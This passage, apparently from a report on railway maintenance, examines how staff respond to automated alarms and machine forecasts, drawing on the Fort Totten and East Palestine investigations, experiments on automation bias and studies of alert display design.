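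The screeners rated their trust in the aid at only about 3 out of 7. They still found 90 to 93% of the bombs, although the aid marked only 75%, and they followed correct alarms far more often than incorrect ones. This suggests that trained staff can keep using an aid they do not trust much, provided they can see the evidence for themselves. Huegli and colleagues gave all three groups the same number of incorrect alarms, so the experiment cannot show what happens as false alarms become more frequent.

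Some of the incorrect alarms marked a harmless part of a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere. Screeners who received such alarms missed knives roughly 8 percentage points more often. A railway alert could have a similar effect if it named the wrong component. A crew sent to look for friction might check the slide plates, find them clean and leave without noticing a loose connection.

### From a joystick to a maintenance depot

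Like maintenance technicians, Dixon's students had other work to do, the evidence was hard to read, and checking it took effort. But the differences are too large to apply the effect sizes to railways.

Failures occurred in half of the students' trials, and 56% of the alerts in the false-alarm group were true. The share of true alerts may be much lower on a railway, where faults are rare. The screen also flashed green or red after every trial to show students whether they were right, while technicians may never find out. Students could check an alert by glancing at a gauge, but technicians may have to visit the track at night. A delay of 1.3 seconds mattered in the experiment because students had only seconds to respond, but it would make no difference when responding to a forecast about next month.

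Students also had no experience of the equipment and no responsibility for an accident. Technicians have experience, responsibility and colleagues to ask, which could make them better at picking out the true alerts. They could also become more convinced that alerts are false, since they may see the same false alarm for years instead of an hour. Airport screeners are closer to technicians, but they too had the evidence in front of them and had to decide within 15 seconds.

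### The track circuit at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the collision and described in detail alarms that staff could not use.

NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains that each of the metro's track circuits sends a signal through the rails from a transmitter to a receiver. A train's wheels divert the signal, and when the receiver stops picking it up, the train-control system treats that section of track as occupied. Five days before the collision, a crew replaced the device that feeds the signal into the rails on circuit B2-304. They had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% to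 make the circuit work. At that power, a stray signal travelled through the equipment racks to the receiver, which responded as if it were the signal from the rails. The circuit could therefore show the track as empty when a train was on it.

The circuit missed almost every train for the next five days. Each train lost its speed command when it entered the section, which made it slow down, but it coasted into the next section and the system detected it again. On 22 June, one train entered the faulty section at only about 25 mph because of congestion and stopped inside it. The system treated the track as clear and commanded the following train to accelerate to 55 mph. Its operator applied the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until it was too late to avoid a collision.

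The same circuit also had a less dangerous fault, which staff called bobbing. It switched from vacant to occupied and back with no train nearby, and had done so intermittently since December 2007. A work order from February 2008 stayed open until September, and the entries did not record what anyone had done to fix the fault.

After replacing the device, the crew saw the bobbing again and reported it. They watched two trains pass and believed that the circuit had detected both, but recorded data show that it missed the first. The maintenance desk opened a work order at 6:50 that morning, but nobody acted on it before the collision five days later. In that time, maintenance staff completed 48 other work orders, mostly for faults that stopped controllers from setting routes. A superintendent told investigators that work affecting train movements took priority. That rule was reasonable for a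 circuit that was only bobbing, and it shows that staff can postpone a dangerous fault even when they are not tired of alarms.

### Eight thousand alarms a week

Software in the control centre checked the track-circuit readings for impossible patterns. Each week it produced about 5,000 "failed occupied" alarms, for circuits that showed a train where none could be, and about 3,000 "failed vacant" alarms, for circuits that seemed to have lost a train. Together they averaged 48 an hour, day and night. If the three control consoles shared them equally, each received 16 an hour, not counting other alarms, which is more than the 12 an hour considered manageable in process-industry guidance.

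Controllers had to acknowledge a "major" alarm, and someone then had to delete it by hand. If nobody acknowledged a "minor" alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. The transit authority had classed both kinds of track-circuit alarm as minor because bobbing circuits produced so many of them. A coloured symbol stayed on the track diagram after the message disappeared, but it returned to normal whenever the circuit seemed to be working.

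Another rule removed "ghost trains", which were train symbols the software created from false readings. If every reading beneath a symbol disappeared for 30 seconds, the software deleted the symbol without raising an alarm. It created and deleted more than 1,000 ghost trains a week. The same rule could delete the symbol for a real train that had stopped on a faulty circuit.

The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to know that a collision was coming or to warn either operator. It blamed the design of the information system and the number of alarms. It judged that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. The investigators inferred this without measuring how controllers' responses had changed over time.

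The Fort Totten collision is stronger evidence of a badly managed alarm system than of the cry-wolf effect in individual staff. Even a fully attentive controller would have seen an alarm that looked like thousands of others, and investigators could not establish what controllers were supposed to do about it. The display was never designed to warn of collisions.

It is also a single accident with several causes, and the alarms came from fixed rules about the present state of a train-control system, not from machine-learning forecasts. The case shows what can happen when a frequent nuisance and a rare danger produce the same message, but it can't show how staff would respond to a forecast that a track circuit has a 30% chance of failing within a month.

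### Repair the equipment or ask for more attention?

About 100 of the metro's 3,000 track circuits produced most of the alarms of both kinds. Those circuits therefore averaged more than 40 alarms a week each, while the others averaged fewer than 1.4. Repairing those 100 circuits would have removed over half of the 8,000 alarms and made the rest more informative.

Asking controllers to be more vigilant would have meant asking them to investigate every alarm. If each alarm took two minutes, a figure assumed here for illustration, this would have taken 267 hours a week, the equivalent of more than one and a half people working around the clock. Dixon's experiment also suggests that extra checking has limits. The students knew that the aid gave false alarms, could earn bonuses, and seem to have checked the gauge before responding, yet they still did worse than students with no aid.

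Attentive staff can still prevent an accident. In June 2005, another of the metro's track circuits failed to detect stopped trains in a tunnel near Rosslyn station. Two operators saw a train ahead and braked, stopping about 50 and 20 feet short of it by their own estimates. An engineer then overheard a remark about the emergency braking, asked for the data and, with colleagues, traced the near-collisions to the circuit. But a railway can't rely on this kind of attention, because operators may not see a train in time and the engineer heard the remark by chance.

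The Rosslyn investigation produced better remedies than relying on staff vigilance. Engineers found that a faulty circuit could pass a test at its ends but fail one in the middle, so they told technicians to test the middle too. They also wrote a program to search past readings for circuits that had stopped detecting a train that was still there. The program looked for sections that showed empty within three seconds of a train entering the next section. A four-car train cannot completely leave a section that quickly, so the circuit had probably stopped detecting it. The program could distinguish this dangerous fault from ordinary bobbing, which the control-room alarms did not do.

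Four years later, neither remedy was being used properly. Engineers had recommended running the program every month, but the authority found no record that anyone had. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the transit authority, reports that none of the five technicians and one supervisor interviewed knew about the 2005 instruction to test the middle of the circuit. According to NTSB, the probable cause included both the failure of the track-circuit equipment and the authority's failure to ensure that this test was used. NTSB listed poor maintenance and monitoring of the train-control system and a lack of safety culture among the contributing factors, but not inattention by controllers.

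Removing alerts needs more care than repairing the equipment that triggers them. Automatic deletion kept the controllers' screens clearer, but it left the faulty circuits in place and deleted the few important alarms with the rest. An alert is safe to remove only when engineers know what causes it and have another way to detect any dangerous fault that triggers the same alert.

After the collision, the authority planned to add a warning to its test procedures that technicians must not pass a bobbing circuit until someone has found and corrected the cause. It also began work on immediate alerts to controllers when a circuit lost detection of a train. The first step was to improve the program's rule to reduce false alarms.

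## When do staff rely too much on a forecast or on the absence of an alert?

When a system is usually right or usually silent, staff can trust it more than its accuracy warrants. Washington's controllers had the opposite problem, because they received too many alarms to take each one seriously. Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on a wrong output, for example by replacing a healthy motor because a model classed it as "critical". In an error of omission, someone fails to look or act because no alert came. For example, a technician might hear that a set of points is moving slowly but leave it alone because the screen shows it as healthy.

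Most of the evidence comes from experiments in medicine and other fields. The main railway evidence is the investigation of the East Palestine derailment, where detectors applied fixed rules to bearing temperatures. None of the evidence comes from railway staff using machine-learning forecasts.

### Wrong advice and misleading silence

Researchers once tended to study two kinds of over-reliance separately. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's output over evidence that contradicts it, and complacency is checking an automated system too little. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained both in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. A busy technician may therefore pay the least attention to a system that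 rarely fails, because it seems to need the least checking.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested how people responded when a system failed for the first time after working correctly many times. They compared failures in which the system gave wrong advice with failures in which it gave none. Railway staff using a good model would be in a similar position, except that the first failure might come after months.

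The absence of an alert is especially hard to judge when faults are rare. In the hypothetical network of 10,000 point machines, five are developing a fault. A model that catches 90% of faults misses an average of 0.5 of these. Roughly 9,900 machines produce no alert, so 99.995% of them are healthy. If the model caught only half the faults, the figure would still be 99.975%. A technician could work with either model for years without noticing the difference, although the second misses five times as many faults.

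Staff don't need to inspect a machine that has no alert unless they have other evidence of a fault. Under the cost rule for inspections, a visit is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 2.5%, and for a machine with no alert it is about 0.005%. Staff rely too much on the absence of an alert when they let it overrule other evidence. If a signaller's report of slow points makes a fault 1,000 times as likely, the chance rises to about 5%, and someone should inspect the machine.

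### How much checking is enough?

Staff can also have good reason to check a model's outputs less as the model improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) analyses this with a theoretical model of a worker who weighs time spent checking against the consequences of missed errors.

To illustrate its predictions with invented numbers, suppose each minute of checking halves the chance that an error gets through, and an undetected error does as much harm as losing 144 minutes of work. If the system is wrong 8% of the time, the worker should check each output for three minutes, which lets errors through in 1% of cases. If the system improves and is wrong only 2% of the time, the worker should check for one minute, and errors still get through in 1% of cases. The better system saves two minutes of checking per output but doesn't reduce undetected errors.

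Suppose the system is wrong 4% of the time but the worker believes the figure is 1%. At 1%, checking would not be worth the time, so the worker doesn't check, and errors get through in 4% of cases. If the worker had known the true figure and checked for two minutes, errors would have got through in only 1% of cases. *Counting the Bandages* therefore predicts that over-trust makes work faster and worse. The paper tested this with AI reviewers, so the prediction still needs testing on people.

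### How often do people follow wrong advice?

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a very large effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, aided by suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
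|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these cases right. Each gap in the table is somewhat larger than the harm, because it also includes the benefit of correct suggestions.

The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They made an initial estimate before receiving the AI's advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 overturned a correct judgement.

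The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 out of 560). The 560 include cases where the advice was right or agreed with the expert, so this is not the share of wrong advice that experts followed. When experts switched, 57% of the changes were for the worse. Under time pressure, the rate stayed the same, but the experts' estimates were less accurate.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. They too gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. One group switched to a wrong answer at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than that. A railway that looks only for over-reliance could therefore miss the more common mistake. Answering first may explain part of the difference from the radiologists, since people who have already committed to an answer can compare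 it with the advice.

The choice of participants matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Studies of this kind that did find the bias had much weaker evidence for it. Many of the remaining studies used online workers who had no stake in the answer and wanted to finish quickly.

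This suggests that maintenance technicians would follow wrong advice less often than the online workers did. But in most of the studies that found automation bias, people had to make predictions, and according to the survey, the difficulty of such tasks can increase the bias. A technician looking at a health forecast also has to judge something that has not happened yet.

### What inspection work adds

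Experiments on finding defects are closer to the railway's problem. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) studied people looking for visual defects in video games. AI help improved detection overall, but it misled testers when the AI reported a defect that was not there or missed a real one. Background knowledge helped somewhat. When the AI described an image correctly but misjudged whether it was defective, testers with both AI help and detailed knowledge did best, though they were right only 54.6% of the time.

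*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a working kitchen-appliance factory where a camera on a robot arm inspects the panels. Operators looked at the panel 82% less often than before. A check took 61 seconds instead of 82, and the station needed one operator instead of three. Several operators said they felt less engaged when robots took over part of the task, and they were cautious about leaving quality decisions to AI.

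The factory installed the camera partly to save operators this work, so the 82% drop alone does not suggest over-reliance. It would if more defects got past the station. The remaining operator also has fewer colleagues to notice a mistake now that two have left.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked with AI-suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this required extra work, and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. A planner faces similar extra work if they can accept an alert with one click but must write a reason for rejecting it.

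Loss of skill could make both errors worse. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* warns that people may rely on a system's output instead of searching and reasoning themselves. If railway crews visited only machines with alerts, they would get little practice at finding the faults the model misses. They would then be less able to override the model, and a fault that triggered no alert would be more dangerous. This is a plausible concern rather than a measured effect in railway maintenance.

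Accountability can make staff more or less likely to rely on a forecast. A planner who expects blame for ignoring a true alert, but not for acting on a false one, has a reason to follow every alert. However, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a field experiment, found that workers accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when the person evaluating them could see how much they relied on the AI. Holding staff to account for agreeing with a system may therefore discourage them from taking good advice as well as bad.

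### From Sebring to East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed after a wheel bearing on the train's 23rd car overheated. Eleven of the derailed cars were tank cars carrying hazardous materials, and an evacuation affected about 2,100 residents for five days. The Federal Railroad Administration investigated the detectors, the rules for using their readings and the staff who received the alerts.

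The detectors measured how much hotter each bearing was than the surrounding air. Above 200°F (111°C), the system sent an "absolute alert" to a remote monitoring desk and announced it to the crew by radio. Other conditions produced a "non-critical alert", which went only to the desk:

- a bearing more than 170°F (94°C), but not more than 200°F, above the air temperature
- a bearing 115°F (64°C) hotter than the one at the other end of its axle
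- a rising trend over several detectors, or a sudden jump between two.

A healthy bearing typically runs 20 to 25°F above the air temperature. Of the last 11 detectors on the route, the first eight measured the bearing that later failed at 21 to 44°F above the air temperature.

| Time | Place | Temperature above the air | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F (21°C) | No alert |
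| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103°F (57°C) | The system sent a non-critical alert to the desk. A security camera filmed fire and sparks from the bearing. |
| 8:46 pm | New Waterford | No reading | Another security camera filmed the bearing glowing. |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F (141°C) | The system produced an absolute alert. |
| 8:54 pm | East Palestine | No reading | The train derailed. |

The railroad did not own the cameras and could not see their footage at the time. The crew heard the radio alert 34 seconds after the bearing passed the East Palestine detector. The engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal, but the bearing failed within about a minute.

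At 8:13, one analyst, working from home, was monitoring alerts from the railroad's entire network. WFMJ's *NTSB HEARING DAY 2 UPDATE* (2023) reports that, according to NTSB officials, an analyst received about 300 alerts in a 12-hour shift. That is one every 2.4 minutes on average. When the Salem alert arrived, the analyst was dealing with absolute alerts on three other trains and did not notice it.

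Noticing the temperature jump might not have made any difference. FRA reports that after a single jump, the analyst was supposed to monitor it, talk to the crew and email the operations centre. The procedure set no deadline, did not require anyone to inspect the car, and did not cover what to do if the analyst failed to respond. In WFMJ's *Norfolk Southern worker says he was simultaneously managing other trains*, the analyst describes a looser rule of thumb of waiting for three "trending alerts" before telling a crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024) reports that one elevated reading would not have led to any action under the railroad's rules. The accounts disagree about whether the analyst should have called the crew, but none describes a requirement to stop the train.

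The rule of thumb could not have worked here, because the next detector was 19 miles away and the bearing was about to fail by the time it reached that detector.

The over-reliance was in the working rules, which let a train continue at normal speed unless a reading was extreme or several readings showed a trend. The analyst did not over-rely on the system, since he never saw the alert. The crew had received no warning and could not measure the bearing's temperature from the cab. ProPublica (2023) found that a company rule also let desk staff tell a crew to disregard an alert and continue at up to 30 mph to the next detector, if the staff had information confirming that this was safe.

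Railway workers also had few chances to catch the fault some other way. In WYSU's *NTSB East Palestine hearings highlight Norfolk Southern's safety culture* (2023), a union representative testified that qualified inspectors never examined the car on its journey, and that the usual inspection time had fallen from about three minutes a side to 30 seconds. An industry representative replied in FreightWaves' *Witness testifies freight car involved in NS train derailment was not inspected* that bearings are sealed, so a visual inspection will not usually reveal a defect. Both had a stake in the dispute. If the industry representative is right, more visual inspections would not have helped much, and the absence of a detector alert was nearly the only evidence that the bearing was safe.

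### What could have stopped the train in time?

At Salem, the detector recorded 103°F for a bearing that was visibly on fire. A more accurate measurement might have given the crew enough warning, because a reading above 200°F would have alerted them 40 minutes before the derailment. FRA concluded that the detectors worked as designed. NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) lists three reasons why the crew had no adequate warning: the difficulty of measuring the temperature inside a bearing, the operating procedures, and the distance between detectors. Both findings can be true, because a correctly calibrated detector can still give a reading far below the temperature inside the bearing.

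Lowering the threshold for stopping a train to 170°F, as the American industry later did, would have made no difference with the same detectors, because the Salem reading was well below both the old and new limits and the East Palestine reading was well above them. Comparing the two ends of the axle would not have helped either. If the other bearing was running at a healthy 20 to 25°F, the difference was about 80°F, well short of the 115°F limit. A stopping limit of 100°F would have caught the fault, but it would also have stopped more trains with healthy bearings.

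An extra detector halfway between Salem and East Palestine would have helped only if the railroad had also changed the threshold. If the reading rose steadily, it would have been about 178°F when the train passed that point at about 8:33 pm. Under the old rules, the detector would have sent another non-critical alert to the same busy desk. A limit of 170°F would have stopped the train about 20 minutes before the derailment.

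A second analyst would have made someone more likely to notice the Salem alert. WYSU reports that the desk's supervisor had repeatedly asked for more staff, and FRA lists staffing as a possible contributing factor. But a second analyst might still have waited for more readings, because the rules did not require stopping the train. Telling the only analyst to be more attentive would have helped even less, because he was right to put three absolute alerts first.

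FRA judged that the crew might have found the failing bearing if the rules had required them to stop and inspect the train after the Salem alert. That rule alone would still have depended on the analyst noticing the alert. Sending the alert directly to the crew, with an instruction to stop, would have been the most reliable change to the procedure. The number of unnecessary stops would depend on how many sudden temperature jumps come from healthy bearings. Stopping might still not have prevented the derailment, since the two other trains in Georgia and Ohio derailed after their crews had stopped and inspected the axles.

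### Would a trend-based forecast have helped?

The system at East Palestine used fixed thresholds, but it also had a rule that compared readings from successive detectors, and that rule produced the Salem alert. A forecast could have added an estimate of what would happen next.

The bearing's reading rose by 65°F in the 26 minutes between Sebring and Salem. At that rate, it would have reached about 200°F by East Palestine, 39 minutes later. A message that the bearing would probably reach the stopping limit around the next detector would have been much more useful than a code for a temperature jump, and the railroad might have treated the alert as urgent. The straight-line estimate was still 53°F too low, because two readings are a poor basis for predicting a failure that is accelerating.

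Temperature alone could not have given an earlier warning. The reading at Sebring was lower than the one at the first of the 11 detectors, so the readings showed no upward trend. In FreightWaves, the bearing researcher Constantine Tarawneh says that vibration sensors on the car can detect a developing defect much earlier. It is unknown whether they would have detected the defect in this bearing.

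Staff would also have needed a rule for acting on a forecast. On 27 February 2023, a little over three weeks after the derailment, the desk told a Norfolk Southern crew in North Carolina that a car was "trending hot" but to proceed, according to a complaint obtained by ABC News. The conductor then found that the car was carrying ethanol. A forecast could even make over-reliance worse. A crew told that a bearing should last until the next detector may feel safer than a crew told nothing, although the forecast may rest on only two readings.

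### How to find over-reliance before an accident does

A railway can test for over-reliance during ordinary work by adding mislabelled power curves to a technician's queue. An engineer could label a healthy point machine's curve "critical" to test for errors of commission, or a faulty machine's curve "healthy" to test for errors of omission. Because the engineer knows the right answer, the railway learns at once whether the technician noticed the wrong label.

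Someone has to withdraw each planted case before it sends a crew onto the track or hides a real fault. Planted cases also take time from real alerts, which would be hard to justify on a desk that receives 25 alerts an hour. The results are imprecise unless there are many cases. If technicians spot 18 out of 20 wrong labels, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is 68% to 99%. Frequent tests may also make staff more careful than usual, so that the results overstate how well they normally perform.

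If nobody normally opens the records of machines labelled healthy, technicians will miss every fault that a test deliberately leaves unflagged. The gap would be in the working rules, and training individual technicians would not fix it.

Staff can judge how far to trust the absence of an alert by inspecting a sample of machines labelled healthy. For rare faults, a random sample would have to be very large. On the invented network, only about one in 20,000 machines without an alert is developing a fault. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, crews would need to make about 60,000 visits, which would cost 30 million at 500 each. If they inspected 300 machines and found no faults, they could conclude only that the fault rate among machines without an alert was probably below 1%, when the rate across the whole network is already only 0.05%.

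The railway can learn more from each visit by choosing machines that score just below the alert threshold, where missed faults should be more common. It should add some random visits, because a model can give a very low score to a type of fault that was not in its training data. Crews can record the condition of machines during scheduled maintenance, which adds little work. Checking whether an alert came before each failure also takes little work, but it finds a missed fault only after the machine has stopped working.

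The railway can also compare what staff decided with what inspections later found. The overall rate of agreement with the model is a poor measure of over-reliance. Suppose two technicians each review 100 outputs, of which 90 are right, and each agrees with 90. One may have accepted all the right outputs and rejected all the wrong ones, while the other may have accepted all ten wrong outputs and rejected ten right ones. The railway can tell these cases apart only by separating the records where the model was right from those where it was wrong.

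*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used this kind of split on 122 questions about which its AI had low confidence, of which the AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People who saw the AI's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. This is a clearer sign of over-reliance than the difference in gains, which would be expected anyway because right answers should help more than wrong ones.

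On a railway, these records will contain few cases in which a technician and the model both wrongly called a machine healthy, because nobody normally inspects a machine after both have called it healthy. If managers score technicians on how often they agree with the model, technicians may start rejecting some outputs just to look independent. The workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* changed their behaviour when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI.

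## How does the design of the display change decisions?

Staff may rely too much on a forecast because they have no way to check it. A technician who sees only the word "critical" can accept it or look for evidence elsewhere. A fuller display can show some of that evidence next to the forecast, but it takes longer to read and can make a wrong forecast more persuasive.

In the one railway experiment on display design, students responded to fixed-threshold wind alarms. The others were set in a simulated chemical plant, simulated baggage screening, a factory and radiology. None gave railway staff a machine-learning health forecast.

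### Wind alarms at three levels of detail

Strong gusts can derail a train, so technicians in British maintenance control centres monitor weather stations and tell drivers to slow down when the wind passes a limit. Dadashi based a laboratory experiment on this work, with 31 students who had never used an alarm system before.

The students first decided whether each of 24 alarms was genuine. They compared the gust speed with a limit (35 mph for one class of train and 45 mph for the rest) and accepted or cancelled the alarm. Next, they cleared 16 alarms by choosing a speed restriction to suit the type of train. In the 30 seconds between alarms, they searched a fault log for point-machine faults.

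Each student worked with one of three levels of information:

- Level 1 gave only what the task required, such as the gust speed and the table of limits.
- Level 2 added context, including any ice alarms.
- Level 3 also gave clues about the next alarm, such as the wind speed at a neighbouring station or the train's route.

| Level | Students | Time to accept or cancel | Errors in 24 alarms | Time to clear | Errors in 16 alarms |
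|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.1 s | 1.30 | 3.7 s | 2.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 5.9 s | 1.40 | 10.0 s | 1.85 |
| 3 | 11 | 8.4 s | 1.09 | 15.9 s | 2.31 |

Students took more than four times as long to clear an alarm at level 3 as at level 1, and the differences in clearance time were statistically significant. Acceptance time doubled, but that difference was not quite significant (*p* ≈ 0.07). Performance on the fault log did not differ significantly between the levels.

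### Did more information change the number of errors?

Acceptance errors did not differ significantly. Dadashi reports a significant overall difference in clearance errors (*F* = 5.87), although the highest and lowest averages differ by less than half an error.

The two published accounts of the same data place that difference between different levels. The thesis reports significant gaps between levels 1 and 2 and between levels 1 and 3. Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples (2017), in *Seeing the woods for the trees*, report gaps between levels 1 and 2 and between levels 2 and 3.

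The averages make the first of these gaps very doubtful. For an *F* of 5.87, the standard deviation within each group would have to be only about 0.3 errors, so nearly everyone in a group would have made the same number of mistakes. Even with so little variation, the gap of 0.15 errors between levels 1 and 2 gives a *t* of about 1.1, below the usual cut-off of about 2.0. But the gap between levels 2 and 3 gives a *t* of about 3.3, so that result fits the other figures.

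The averages are also odd. If each student made a whole number of errors, ten students could average 1.8 or 1.9 but not 1.85, and 11 students could not average 2.31. A misprint or an unexplained way of counting could explain this. Without the original records, the clearance errors are weak evidence in favor of any level of information.

### What the extra seconds mean

The thesis says that the results confirmed its hypotheses. The averages moved in the directions Dadashi had predicted, but most of the differences were not significant. The thesis also says that students performed best at the level Dadashi had expected to suit each task, but in the acceptance task they made the fewest errors at level 3, not the expected level 1. The 2017 paper says only that the results "partially confirmed" the hypotheses, which is fairer.

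The slower clearance times are more convincing, but their cause is unclear. Each level contained everything in the level below it, so students at level 3 had more to read as well as a different kind of information. An experiment could separate these two effects by comparing a useful extra fact with an irrelevant one of the same length.

Some of the extra time may also have been useful. Ice on the track called for a different speed restriction, but the level 1 screen did not show ice, so the quick answer from students at that level could have been wrong on a real icy line.

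Students had trouble ignoring information they did not have to use. All ten at level 2 considered the optional ice alarms, and one explained that "there is an option there and you just want to use it". At level 3, only one of the 11 used the train's route to predict the next alarm while clearing the current one. Another said it was unclear when the predicted alarms would happen. A health forecast that does not specify a period would have the same problem.

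Dadashi used students partly because experienced operators would deal with such simple alarms automatically, so the level of information would have little effect on them. That is a good reason, but it also suggests that the effect could be much smaller in a real control room. The sample was also smaller than the 45 participants that a power analysis had recommended.

Dadashi suggests from these results that track workers need level 1, control-room operators level 2 and strategic analysts level 3. The experiment doesn't establish this, because students did the same two tasks at every level and none of them did an analyst's work. But it does give designers a reason to ask what purpose each added fact serves.

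### Graded alerts

A yes-or-no alert gives the same message for a 5% chance of a fault as for a 90% chance. A graded alert separates them, perhaps by colour, so staff can respond differently to each.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested how display design changes decisions, using 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. An automatic system checked 100 containers and gave 68 alerts, of which about 29 were true. Students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container, while also doing subtraction. They had no other evidence about the containers, but they knew what share of the alerts in each colour was true.

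| Colours used for alerts | Share of alerts that were true | Alerts students acted on | Unnecessary repairs (estimate) | True alerts ignored (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 43% | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 |
| Red and yellow | 88% and 29% | 16 of 16 and 12 of 52 | 10 | 12 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 88%, 50% and 18% | 16 of 16, 12 of 18 and 1 of 34 | 9 | 9 |

The values in the last two columns are calculated on the assumption that students chose at random among alerts of the same colour. The measured results were similar. Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two colours than with one, and fewer still with three. The reduction came from fewer unnecessary repairs, as the number of missed faults did not differ significantly.

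Students lost the same two points for a missed fault as for an unnecessary repair, so they were right to ignore a yellow alert with an 18% chance of being true. On the invented network, however, the cost rule for inspections justifies a visit at any chance above 2.5%, and ignoring a yellow alert would lose 3,100 on average. The railway should therefore set its colour bands by its own costs, so that no band that looks unimportant contains alerts that justify a visit.

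A stricter threshold may work as well as more warning stages. *Do we really need more stages?* compared several systems and found that people distinguished real problems from false ones better with either a four-stage system or a yes-or-no system with a stricter threshold. They also missed the fewest problems with the stricter yes-or-no system, even though it flagged fewer of them, probably because they acted on more of the alerts they received.

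The newest of these experiments is less favourable to graded alerts. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) had 18 graduate students look for weapons and blades in simulated subway baggage. A yes-or-no aid labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe", and a graded aid added "Warning" and "Possible safe". When the aids were right 70% or 80% of the time, students' performance did not differ significantly between them. At 90%, students did significantly worse with the graded aid than with the yes-or-no aid, and worse than the graded aid would have done alone.

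That result needs to be replicated, because each accuracy level had only six students. At 90% accuracy, the graded aid used its two uncertain labels on 16 images in 100, and guessing on all 16 would have lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Students therefore either overruled some of the confident labels as well or did badly by chance.

Zhou also asked students about trust, and at 90% they gave the highest ratings to a third design, which hid every image that the aid classified as safe. Zhou did not compare students' accuracy across the three designs, so the ratings show only that students liked this one. On a railway, a similar design would remove any chance of noticing a fault that the model had missed.

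### Probabilities and ranges

Showing the probability of a fault as a number lets a planner compare it directly with the cost of a visit, whereas a single colour can cover a wide range of probabilities. The number helps only if the model is calibrated, and the display must state the event and period it refers to. Without that label, "20%" could mean the chance of failure this month, the chance that the diagnosis is right, or the share of a part's life that remains.

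Wiczorek and colleagues provide indirect support for showing probabilities. The students in their experiment knew what share of the alerts in each colour were true, and acted accordingly. But they learned those shares before the test began and did not see a separate probability with each alert, so the experiment did not test whether showing "18%" works better than showing "yellow".

Showing a range matters most when it changes the date of the work. Suppose a model estimates that a point machine has 40 days left, and the line is due to close on day 10 and again on day 30. If the screen shows only "40 days", the planner can't tell how likely the machine is to fail before the second closure. If it shows an 80% chance of failure between days 35 and 45, the planner can probably wait for the second closure. If the 80% range runs from day 8 to day 90, the machine could easily fail before day 30,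 so the first closure is safer.

This argument shows that a range contains useful information, but planners may not use it well. They might still work from the middle of the range, or treat its lower end as a guarantee that nothing will fail sooner. A fair test would give planners the same forecasts with and without ranges, and count how often they chose the cheaper date.

### Trends and similar past cases

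A trend plot lets a technician check a forecast against the machine's history. A steady rise in peak power over three weeks fits growing friction, but a jump on the day a crew fitted a new motor may simply reflect the new motor. The plot must therefore mark maintenance work and cover a long enough period to show such patterns. A harmless 2% rise also looks alarming if the vertical axis starts just below the lowest reading.

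A display can also show similar past cases. Control-room operators in Dadashi's field study already compared new alarms with old ones from memory, and a database could give them more cases and the recorded outcomes. The display should show all the close matches, including machines that kept working. If it shows only the three closest machines that failed, almost any forecast of failure will seem right.

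When crews repair a machine early, no one learns whether it would have failed. Suppose 20 earlier machines had similar power curves, and three failed within a month, 12 kept working, and crews repaired the other five first. The failure rate without repairs could be anywhere from 15% to 40%. The display should list the five repairs separately instead of counting them as failures prevented.

In the wind-alarm experiment, 11 students could see the wind speed at the neighbouring station, which is close to a trend. Five of them used it to anticipate alarms. Dadashi and colleagues credit this for the students' lower number of acceptance errors, but the difference was not significant, so this is only a possible explanation.

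### When an explanation helps

Explanations are meant to show why a model produced its output, for example by highlighting the part of a picture or power curve that most affected the score. They should help if they direct people to evidence people can judge for themselves.

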